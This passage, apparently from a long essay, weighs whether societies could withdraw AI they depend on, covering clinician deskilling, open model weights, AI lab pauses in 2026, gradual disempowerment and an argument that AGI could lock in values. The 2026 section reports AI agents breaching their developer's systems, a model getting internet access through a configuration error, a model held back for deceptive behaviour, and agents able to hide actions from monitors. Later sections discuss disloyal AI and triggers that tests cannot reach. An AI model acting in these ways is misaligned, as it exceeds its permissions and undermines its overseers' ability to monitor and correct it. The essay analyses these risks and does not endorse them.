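The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole fall, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in seventeen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive when it is off.

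But the last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation well. Doctors with AI found fewer adenomas than the same centres had found without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the software running, or something else had changed. Workload could be the cause, since the number of examinations rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and doctors miss more when they are hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. The study can't separate these possibilities because no group of doctors went without AI throughout. The result is a reason for concern and for a better study, but it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse.

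The researchers also did not test whether the skill comes back. A doctor who is out of practice can practise again and perhaps recover it within weeks. The loss is more serious when nobody learned the skill. Suppose that doctors work for 35 years and hospitals stop teaching new ones to find adenomas unaided. After ten years, about 29% of doctors will never have learned. Hospitals could still reverse the change, because the other 71% could teach them. After 35 years, no experienced teachers would be left, and the first few patients of anyone who tried to revive the skill would probably suffer.

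Institutions can prevent this loss of skill if they want to. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it had found that relying on automatic systems was leading to errors. A hospital could likewise switch off its AI for one day a month and record how many adenomas its doctors find.

An employer can also recover a lost skill by hiring, as long as other people still have it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. The reversal was only partial, since Klarna kept the assistant, but it was quick because plenty of people knew how to deal with angry customers. If every company had relied on AI for twenty years, Klarna would have had to train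 new agents from scratch.

### Fewer ideas to go back to

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues (2025), is about a loss of variety in what people believe. Developers train language models on human writing, people read the models' answers and repeat some of them, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this loop strengthens opinions that are already common, whether or not they are true.

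The danger is a kind of double counting. Suppose 100 people each estimate a quantity, with a typical error of 10 units. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has a typical error of about 1. A model learns this average and gives it to all 100 people, who repeat it. If later models count these repetitions as new evidence, then after 10,000 statements the error will appear to be only 0.1. The real error will still be about 1, because nobody has measured anything new. People who then find a better estimate may have trouble convincing anyone.

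Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process and ran simulations in which language models played the users. They also analysed WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They found that the variety of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of some new model versions and stayed lower.

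These drops fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. A new version can attract different users, or the same users with different tasks. If more people come for help with programming, the conversations will become less varied without anyone changing their mind. People also don't necessarily believe the ideas that appear in their chats. In the simulations, the loop reduced variety under the conditions the researchers chose, but those conditions may not hold among people, who also talk to each other and read newspapers.

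If the hypothesis is right, switching AI off would not by itself bring back the lost variety of ideas, though libraries would still contain the neglected ones. The more immediate effect might be on the decision whether to withdraw AI, because people who get most of their information from AI systems may hear fewer arguments for giving them up.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people had already downloaded them. Meta and several Chinese companies have since deliberately published the weights of more powerful models.

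*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI models, which spread at little cost once their weights are public, with nuclear technology, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. Governments can count warheads, but they have no practical way to find every copy of a model's weights.

Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, but that doesn't mean many people use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The full version needs several hundred gigabytes of memory, so most people use it on servers run by companies, which governments can regulate. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's own chatbot that same month. Italians could still download the weights, but hardly any had a computer that could run the full model.

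Published weights therefore rule out one kind of reversal, which is making sure that nobody has the technology. That matters a great deal to someone worried about criminals or hostile states, but much less for the argument about dependence, because a hospital does not come to rely on a model just because a stranger has a copy.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies slowed or stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. These decisions are the best evidence so far on whether anyone can halt AI development.

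In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It shut down a service used for training. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. But the pause "did not halt all research", OpenAI said in another statement, since some work resumed under tighter controls.

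On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked and disclosed this three weeks later in a statement covered by The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

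OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised and at telling them what it had done. Less than two months later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

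On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

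A company can evidently stop training a model at short notice, even at considerable expense, which counts against the idea that nobody can stop AI development. But each pause was short and was meant to make further development safer. No company withdrew a model that customers already relied on, so the pauses provide little evidence about the third premise, which concerns withdrawing AI that people depend on.

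Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that some delay was real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

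Anthropic's announcement also suggests how much rivalry limits a company acting alone. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by delaying six weeks. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones, but it wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference may partly reflect caution about a new rule, but one would also expect it from a company willing to wait longer if its rivals had to do the same.

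Amodei thinks that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Within hours of his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Nobody has yet shown how to enforce either plan in China. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He may be right, but his company would lose most of its business if AI development stopped.

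### Taking away a system that people already use

Companies remove AI models from service fairly often, usually because they have a newer one to offer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

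The episode shows that users can object strongly to losing a system that no essential service depends on, and that a company can remove it anyway. Such removals are easy because there is a substitute. Users of GPT-4o could move to GPT-5, which did the same jobs, much as countries could replace CFCs and keep their refrigerators. A ban on all language models would leave users with nothing similar. Replacing one model with another may even increase people's dependence on AI, because they hand over more work as the models improve.

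The closest thing to a test of full withdrawal happened in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. The block began at the end of March 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a code-sharing website, to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe.

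Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis covered more than 8,000 professional users. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while more Italians turned to tools to get around internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the results changed so much between samples, they are weak evidence about productivity, but they do suggest that Italian programmers coped with the ban.

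ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and anyone determined to use it could get around the block. A ban today would cause more disruption, particularly at software companies that have reorganised their work around agents. The extent can only be guessed, because no government has tried to remove language models from an economy that uses them heavily. If Collingridge was right that a technology is easiest to control before people depend on it, most small businesses could still give up language models with little disruption.

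### Whether people would keep the power to reverse course

A society that could manage without AI might still fail to withdraw it, because the people who wanted it withdrawn could not make their institutions act. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that growing reliance on AI could lead to this situation.

One argument starts from the observation that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. People have some control through voting and consumer choice, and also through their work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a company has to offer terms that its staff will accept.

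If AI did most of the work, these institutions would need people less. Suppose dockers do 90% of the work in a port. When they go on strike, the ships stop moving and the owners have to negotiate. If AI later reduces the dockers' share to 10%, a strike will hardly delay a ship. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil, where governments depend less on taxpayers and are often less responsive to them. They also expect losses of influence to spread from one area to another, for example when companies grown rich from AI use their money to change the law.

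AI could become too embedded to withdraw through a series of individually sensible decisions to use something cheaper and better. No AI system would have to disobey anyone, and no ruler would have to set out to entrench his power. By the time most people regretted the result, they might be unable to undo it.

The paper makes an argument about how institutions work but does not measure how far the process has gone. Pensioners are a difficulty for that argument because they do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on the cooperation of everybody else, including soldiers and officials. That seems fair, but it leaves open how much of pensioners' influence comes from other people's work and how much from the vote itself.

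In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change much more slowly than the technology does. They cite a survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and give the example of a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it.

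They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. A bank can use a very capable model without letting it move money, and it can monitor the model, limit its access or shut it down. They expect that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking AI, and that companies that lose control of their systems will lose customers and face regulators. People would then still be indispensable, though in different jobs.

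The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe is gradual, so slow adoption does not rule it out. A country that hands over its work to AI in forty years could end up in the same position as one that does it in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that forty years is a long time for elections, lawsuits and new laws to change the outcome, as they did with child labour and dangerous factories. But workers won many of those reforms while factories still needed their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of influence.

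The two sides would also disagree about human supervision. If checking AI becomes people's main job, they have to remain good enough at the work to notice mistakes, and the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that they may not. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat this as an ordinary problem that can be remedied, for example by regular practice without the software. It is less clear whether employers would pay for that practice, since a competitor that skipped it would have lower costs until something went wrong.

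The events of 2026 partly support each side. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. This gives reason to doubt companies' control over their systems. But OpenAI let outsiders look for such flaws and stopped its own training when its controls failed. It also said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

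Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits most small businesses, which treat AI as an extra tool. It fits AI companies less well, because they have come to rely on AI to keep up with one another. If other industries come to rely on AI in the same way, adoption surveys may be slow to show it, because they count a firm as a user whether it could drop AI tomorrow or would collapse without it. A better test would be for firms to run for a week without AI and see what stops working.

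## Whether AI could hold values and institutions fixed for very long periods

A society that could not give up AI might still continue to change its rulers, laws and beliefs, as electrified societies have done. To keep them fixed, someone would have to block all the usual ways political orders end. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, October 2022) that AGI would make this technically feasible. They discuss what people could build, but say little about whether anyone would build it.

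They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

- People could store detailed descriptions of values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, people could build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the goals themselves told them to stop.
- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could keep going for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

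The goals don't have to be a tyrant's. Their examples include an institution that ensures people always make major decisions democratically and one that enforces a ban on certain weapons. A society could also protect itself against all changes except those it approves of, such as changes made by voting.

These periods are far outside historical experience. A government with a 1% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average annual risk of about 1 in 1.4 million.

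### Why past regimes fell

No regime has come close to that standard, which seems a good reason to doubt that one ever will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply in a world with AGI. They discuss foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion, but don't claim the list is complete.

Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century, and foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Foreigners can also weaken a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries. But AGI would not create a world government by itself, and the paper claims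 only that one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it. The paper therefore mostly assumes, rather than shows, that this cause of instability would be gone.

New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented every major technology. It might stop mattering sooner, because a government that already had overwhelming force and could produce any number of loyal AI systems would have little to fear from a small group with a new invention.

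One exception is an institution whose goals can conflict. For example, an institution might aim to stay in power, obey the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology leads people to want a different system, the institution has to give up one of those goals. Some combinations of values are therefore harder to keep fixed than others, and humane combinations may be among the harder ones.

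Rebellions succeed in two ways. In the first, the army or police join the rebels, or stand aside when they could have stopped them. AGI would remove this danger to a regime if loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials. The regime would then be deliberately taking away the kind of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues worried people might lose by accident. In the second, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal, which can happen only if the regime isn't much stronger than its population.

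### How much difference a ruler's death makes

Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. He thinks an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia, according to *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview.

Their guest, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had fitted a statistical model to a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power. Removing the effect of ageing from the model extended the average authoritarian leader's rule by only four years, from an average of about twelve. New dictators have many enemies and often lose power quickly. The risk drops as they get rid of their rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. By Sandberg's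 account, relatively few die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the people around them.

He called it "a little statistical model", and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say the full results are still forthcoming, so the figure is only rough. An average is also a poor guide to the rulers who matter most for lock-in. If one dictator in a hundred gained 400 years and the other ninety-nine gained nothing, the average gain would be four years.

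Age matters much more for rulers who have already lasted a long time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied the 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, other than monarchies, who held power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Among those who ruled for at least twenty years, the most common way to lose power was dying in office (31%), followed by protests (24%). Coups removed only 10%. Half of the long-serving rulers who were 65 or older and had concentrated power in their own hands died in office. Without ageing, some of them would have been overthrown a few years later, but ageing clearly removes many rulers who have survived other threats to their rule.

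According to the political scientist Jacob Nyrup, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Estimates based mainly on earlier decades may therefore understate the effect longer lives would have now.

A ruler's death rarely brings down the regime, though. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor in the *Journal of Democracy*, examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime lasted through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when leaders left office in other ways, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), Michigan State University's summary of the research. The difference is partly because a dictator who dies in office usually leaves loyal supporters who want to keep their privileges.

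But a regime can survive while its values change. The Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin died in 1953, yet within three years his successors had released large numbers of prisoners and Khrushchev, who eventually succeeded him, had denounced him. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor measured whether regimes survived for a year, which would not capture this kind of change. Caplan has such changes in mind, and anyone trying to keep a set of values fixed would need to prevent them.

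Sandberg's result is good evidence that longer lives alone would not stop political change. It is weaker evidence that an institution run by AI systems could not do so, because such an institution would eliminate rivals as well as ageing. AI systems would have no natural lifespan, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins.

### Storing a goal without loss

People have tried to bind later generations with written texts. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think writing captures too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem created by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a person's brain) or an AGI that had spent a long time going through difficult cases with the founders.

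Hardware makes occasional errors, and over millions of years even rare ones would add up. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and replace any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, the vote fails if at least two are corrupt, and the probability of that is

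3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to be corrupt, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. Each further pair of copies makes failure nearly thirty times rarer.

| Copies | Chance that the vote fails at one check | Chance of at least one failure in a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Practically certain |
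| 7 | 3 in 10 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1% |
| 11 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.04% |

Five copies are plenty for a single check but far too few for a million checks. Eleven copies are enough for a million, and storing eleven copies of a file costs almost nothing. If errors arrive at a steady rate, checking ten times as often also makes a set of three copies about ten times less likely to fail over the same period.

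Engineers can protect data more efficiently than by storing whole copies. A theorem in information theory shows that, for long enough messages, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. If 1% of bits flip at random, about 9% extra space is enough in principle. To correct errors that occur while a computer is working, engineers can run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a program of a trillion steps needs roughly twice as many machines per step as a program of a million.

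All of this depends on the errors being independent, or nearly so. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every bit on it at once, however they are encoded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest keeping copies all over the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could reach them all. Distance protects against earthquakes, but not against a mistake that people or machines send to every site, such as a faulty software update.

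Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance between checks that a single fault damages every copy. Eleven copies would then fail about once in 10,000 checks, and so would a thousand, because adding copies doesn't make shared faults rarer. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million checks, the institution would have to make such faults rarer than about 1 in 100 million per check.

People also have to apply a perfectly preserved text to situations its writers never imagined. The wording of the US First Amendment has not changed since 1791, but it does not specify how freedom of the press applies to websites, so judges have had to decide. An institution founded today to protect "every person" might one day have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts. Storing a mind instead of a text should help, but the mind has to learn about the new situation, and learning may change it.

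### Getting AI systems to share the goal

The institution also needs AI systems that try to pursue the stored goal. This is the alignment problem, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody has solved it. Four years after they wrote, the leading companies were still struggling with it, which was one reason OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Brain emulations would offer a shortcut to preserving a person's values, since a copy starts with them. But people's goals are partly about themselves, so a thousand copies of one ruler might each want to be the ruler. Each copy would also keep changing its mind, as people do. The paper therefore relies mainly on newly designed AGI.

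It argues that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. These systems could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid anyone to run better ones. Their values would only have to be close to the founders'. A ruler might prefer leaving power permanently to an AGI that mostly agreed with him over passing it down a long line of human heirs, each a little further from his views.

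Timing is the weak point, because the problem becomes easier only once an institution has no serious rivals and can develop its AI slowly and test it thoroughly. Before then it has to compete, and competitors who skip the testing may get ahead. The institution that wins may therefore have done so with systems it had no time to examine properly.

According to the paper, if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than politics is to go on as before, although people could still avoid this by agreeing not to build or deploy them. Doubts about whether AI systems can be made loyal are therefore a reason to doubt this kind of lock-in, but they aren't necessarily reassuring.

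### Guarding against value drift

Even a system that starts out with the right goals might not keep them. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Evolution probably left people open to most of these influences because being open to them helped our ancestors, and developers might be able to build an AI system that is immune to some of them. Learning is harder to leave out, because a system that governs anything has to keep track of changes in the world.

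If an AGI stored its goals separately from everything else it knew, learning new facts would not change them, and error correction would protect them from corruption. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that if AGI turns out the same way, nobody could be confident that new experiences would never shift its goals. Error correction would not prevent such shifts, because they occur while the computer is working correctly. A system may also revise the concepts in which its goals are expressed. For example, an AGI required to protect "nations" might come to understand the world so differently that the word no longer referred to anything.

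They therefore propose ways for the *institution* to stay on course even if individual systems sometimes drift.

For routine work, an institution could periodically return each AI system to a tested state, before any drift built up. For jobs that need a long memory, other AI systems with less exposure to causes of drift could supervise and retest the worker. They might not be able to judge every action, but they could block a catastrophic one.

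An AI-run institution facing a novel or very important decision could start up an unused copy of its original AI system, explain the situation and ask what to do. To reduce the influence of whoever did the explaining, it could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. This seems the most promising of the proposals, and it would probably work well for the first few decades. After 100,000 years, though, a copy would need to learn a vast amount of history and science before it could understand the question, and that learning might change its values. If it received only a short briefing, it would depend on the systems it was meant to check.

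The institution could also let many systems vote. Voting removes effectively random drift, for the same reason that it removes random storage errors, but it makes systematic drift worse. Suppose a new argument has a 60% chance of persuading any one copy. It would then persuade a majority of three copies 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time.

Tests could catch some disloyal AI systems. Supervisors could put a copy of a system through thousands of simulated crises and watch what it did, and a tester as capable as the system would know how to make the simulations convincing. But some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, a disloyal system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The system could check the factors instantly by multiplying them, but testers could never produce them to see what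 happened, because finding the prime factors of such a large number can be practically impossible.

The paper proposes supervising any system that meets an unprecedented input and inspecting the system's internal states. A computer's internal states can be inspected, unlike a courtier's thoughts, but they are hard to interpret. The paper cites a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, came to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail. It predicts that AGI will speed this work up, and says it is more likely than not that an institution willing to put resources into transparency could eventually get a high degree of it. This is plausible, but it means using AI systems to certify AI systems, so a flaw they all shared could go unnoticed.

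As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems away from anything that might change their values. It would settle some dilemmas badly rather than let the systems reason too deeply about them. In the extreme case, it would stop all philosophy, or even all technological and social change, so that no situation arose that the founders' instructions didn't cover.

An institution that wanted to keep its values fixed might have to ban philosophy, because careful thinkers who start with different values could end up agreeing. This could happen if moral realism is true, so that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, and good reasoning tends to find those claims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention another possible route to agreement, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which is the theory that agents may have reason to cooperate with distant beings who reason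 as they do, even without any contact. They accept that if such convergence happened, their claim that people could stabilise many different sets of values would be false for any institution that took philosophy seriously. Institutions could then keep their original values only by refusing to ask certain questions.

Convergence could still produce a stable future, in which everyone holds the same values for a billion years. But the outcome would then depend much less on who had founded the institution, so the struggle to control early AGI would matter less for the very long run, unless someone who refused to reflect won it. Nobody knows whether thoughtful people would converge. Philosophers haven't after some 2,500 years, although they have worked with short lives and frequent interruptions.

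### Surviving disasters and enemies

Natural disasters alone could destroy an institution as fragile as humanity. The paper quotes Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that rate, such an institution would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

An AI civilisation should survive natural threats better than a human one. It would not catch human diseases. It could survive an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption if it had nuclear power or enough stored energy, because the main global danger from both is dust that blocks the sun and kills plants. The institution would also keep copies of everything it needed to rebuild, stored in many places.

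Human enemies are a harder problem, because they can look for weaknesses. The third claim is about a "dominant institution", which already has uncontested economic and military power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Those systems would run the essential services, so a strike by human workers would achieve nothing. They could also watch everyone. To show this is feasible, the paper describes a scenario in which each person is constantly watched by their own AGI.

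In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips, whose combined computing power was probably at least that of a human brain. Using eight such chips to watch each of the world's eight billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. If the price fell tenfold every ten years, total surveillance would be expensive but affordable after twenty years, at $7 trillion a year, or about 6% of today's world output. According to the paper, AGI should also make the world much richer.

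According to the paper, such extreme measures would probably be unnecessary. It might be enough to stop people from acquiring very destructive weapons, building a rival power or leaving for parts of space that the institution didn't control. People could otherwise keep most of their privacy, and perhaps even the vote. The institution might also need to ban AI more capable than its own, because its systems could not reliably monitor it.

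Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. A world with thousands of separate computer systems can survive the failure of any one, but a single worldwide institution might have a weakness that brought all of it down. This is the same shared-fault problem, but with intelligent people searching for the fault.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

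Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption "solid". They are less certain that AI systems could be made to pursue a goal faithfully and keep pursuing it. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

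That ranking seems right for storage and natural disasters. It rates defence too highly, because an institution that can't rely on its own AI systems can't use them to watch everybody else. So the argument about preventing disruption is only as strong as the argument about loyalty.

The institution could start out imperfect, aim to survive for a few decades, use that time to learn how to survive for a few centuries, and so on. If its risk of collapse stayed at 10% per century, it would be certain to fall eventually, but if the risk started at 10% and halved every century, it would have an 81% chance of never falling. Whether any institution could keep reducing its risk indefinitely is unknown.

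They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology altogether, which would make changes in values easy to avoid. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if no alien civilisation interferes, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. These are probabilities that someone *could* build such a society, and they rest on judgement because no experiment could test them.

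The longer period also rules out the easiest method, which is to freeze technology early. The sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life within one to two billion years. An institution that froze technology before people could settle elsewhere would keep its values intact only until then.

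## How likely a permanent fixing is

People might not build an institution that kept its values fixed for millions of years, even if they could. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill thinks it "reasonably likely" that events in the lifetimes of people now alive will affect the value of the future for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, though he says he isn't confident of this.

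MacAskill is replying to people who believe that the effects of our actions, other than extinction, fade over long enough periods. Many of them also worry about an AI takeover, but he points out that AI systems that had disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run is therefore already comparing two civilisations. He sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but refuse to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

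### What the estimate means

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is then 2,500. If events this century move the chance of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance falls by a third, to about 1,660.

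A one-in-three chance that everything is settled this century, and otherwise nothing, would reduce the expected variance by the same amount. But the estimate could also be right if nothing became completely fixed, so it is not a one-in-three chance of lock-in. MacAskill doesn't calculate the estimate from anything, so it is best read as a summary of his judgement.

It also doesn't show whether anyone could foresee which events would make the future better or worse, which is one of his three conditions for a lasting effect that matters. Such foresight seems possible for some events, such as a dictator taking over the world, but is harder for others, such as people coming to live for thousands of years. They might cling to their opinions, or they might learn from more mistakes than anyone has time to make now.

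### Controlling the next generation

MacAskill thinks people could control the distant future through AI-run institutions, but also by staying alive. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Ending ageing alone might not lengthen the average dictator's rule by much, as Sandberg found, but a ruler who could also choose loyal successors and soldiers would be much harder to remove.

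People could also design the beings that come after them. MacAskill expects most of the beings created after AGI to be AI systems, and their makers will choose the systems' preferences. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to spy on a population that had been designed to support him.

Values could become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, loving parents could end it by ensuring that their children shared their morals. In an invented example, if each generation keeps 95% of its parents' values, less than 1% of the original values will remain after a hundred generations, compared with about 90% if each keeps 99.9%.

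Finally, people might alter their own minds. A religious believer could remove the ability to doubt, or a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. MacAskill thinks social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make similar changes, such as giving themselves an unshakeable horror of views their community condemns. Someone who altered his mind to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, would have little reason to undo the change. Such choices would affect the long run mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

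### Borders between the stars

Throughout history, conquest has brought down governments that nothing else could. It would stop doing so if the world became permanently defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory was much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage, but new weapons ended it each time.

MacAskill thinks star systems are more likely than not to be defence-dominant. An attacker would have to cross several light years in view of the defender, and would know only where its targets had been years earlier. The defender could surround the system with dust. A ship hitting one gram of dust at 90% of the speed of light would release as much energy as about 28,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The defender could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker had come for.

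In that case, the first division of space could last indefinitely. Space would go to the most powerful groups at the time if settlers could keep whatever they reached first, or to the richest buyers if governments auctioned the stars. MacAskill adds in a footnote that fixed borders would not amount to lock-in by themselves, because ideas could still spread across them.

He argues that all this could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He says a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. But one hour of that output equals roughly two billion years of human energy use at the present rate, so someone would first have to build an industry far larger than anything on Earth.

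### Why people would want to

MacAskill expects people to use this kind of control because they have so often tried to eliminate rival beliefs without it. In the web version of his Forethought essay, he lists religious and political purges, including the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229. The crusaders killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. He also mentions Mary I's burning of Protestants, Stalin's Great Terror and Pol Pot's abolition of religion in Cambodia.

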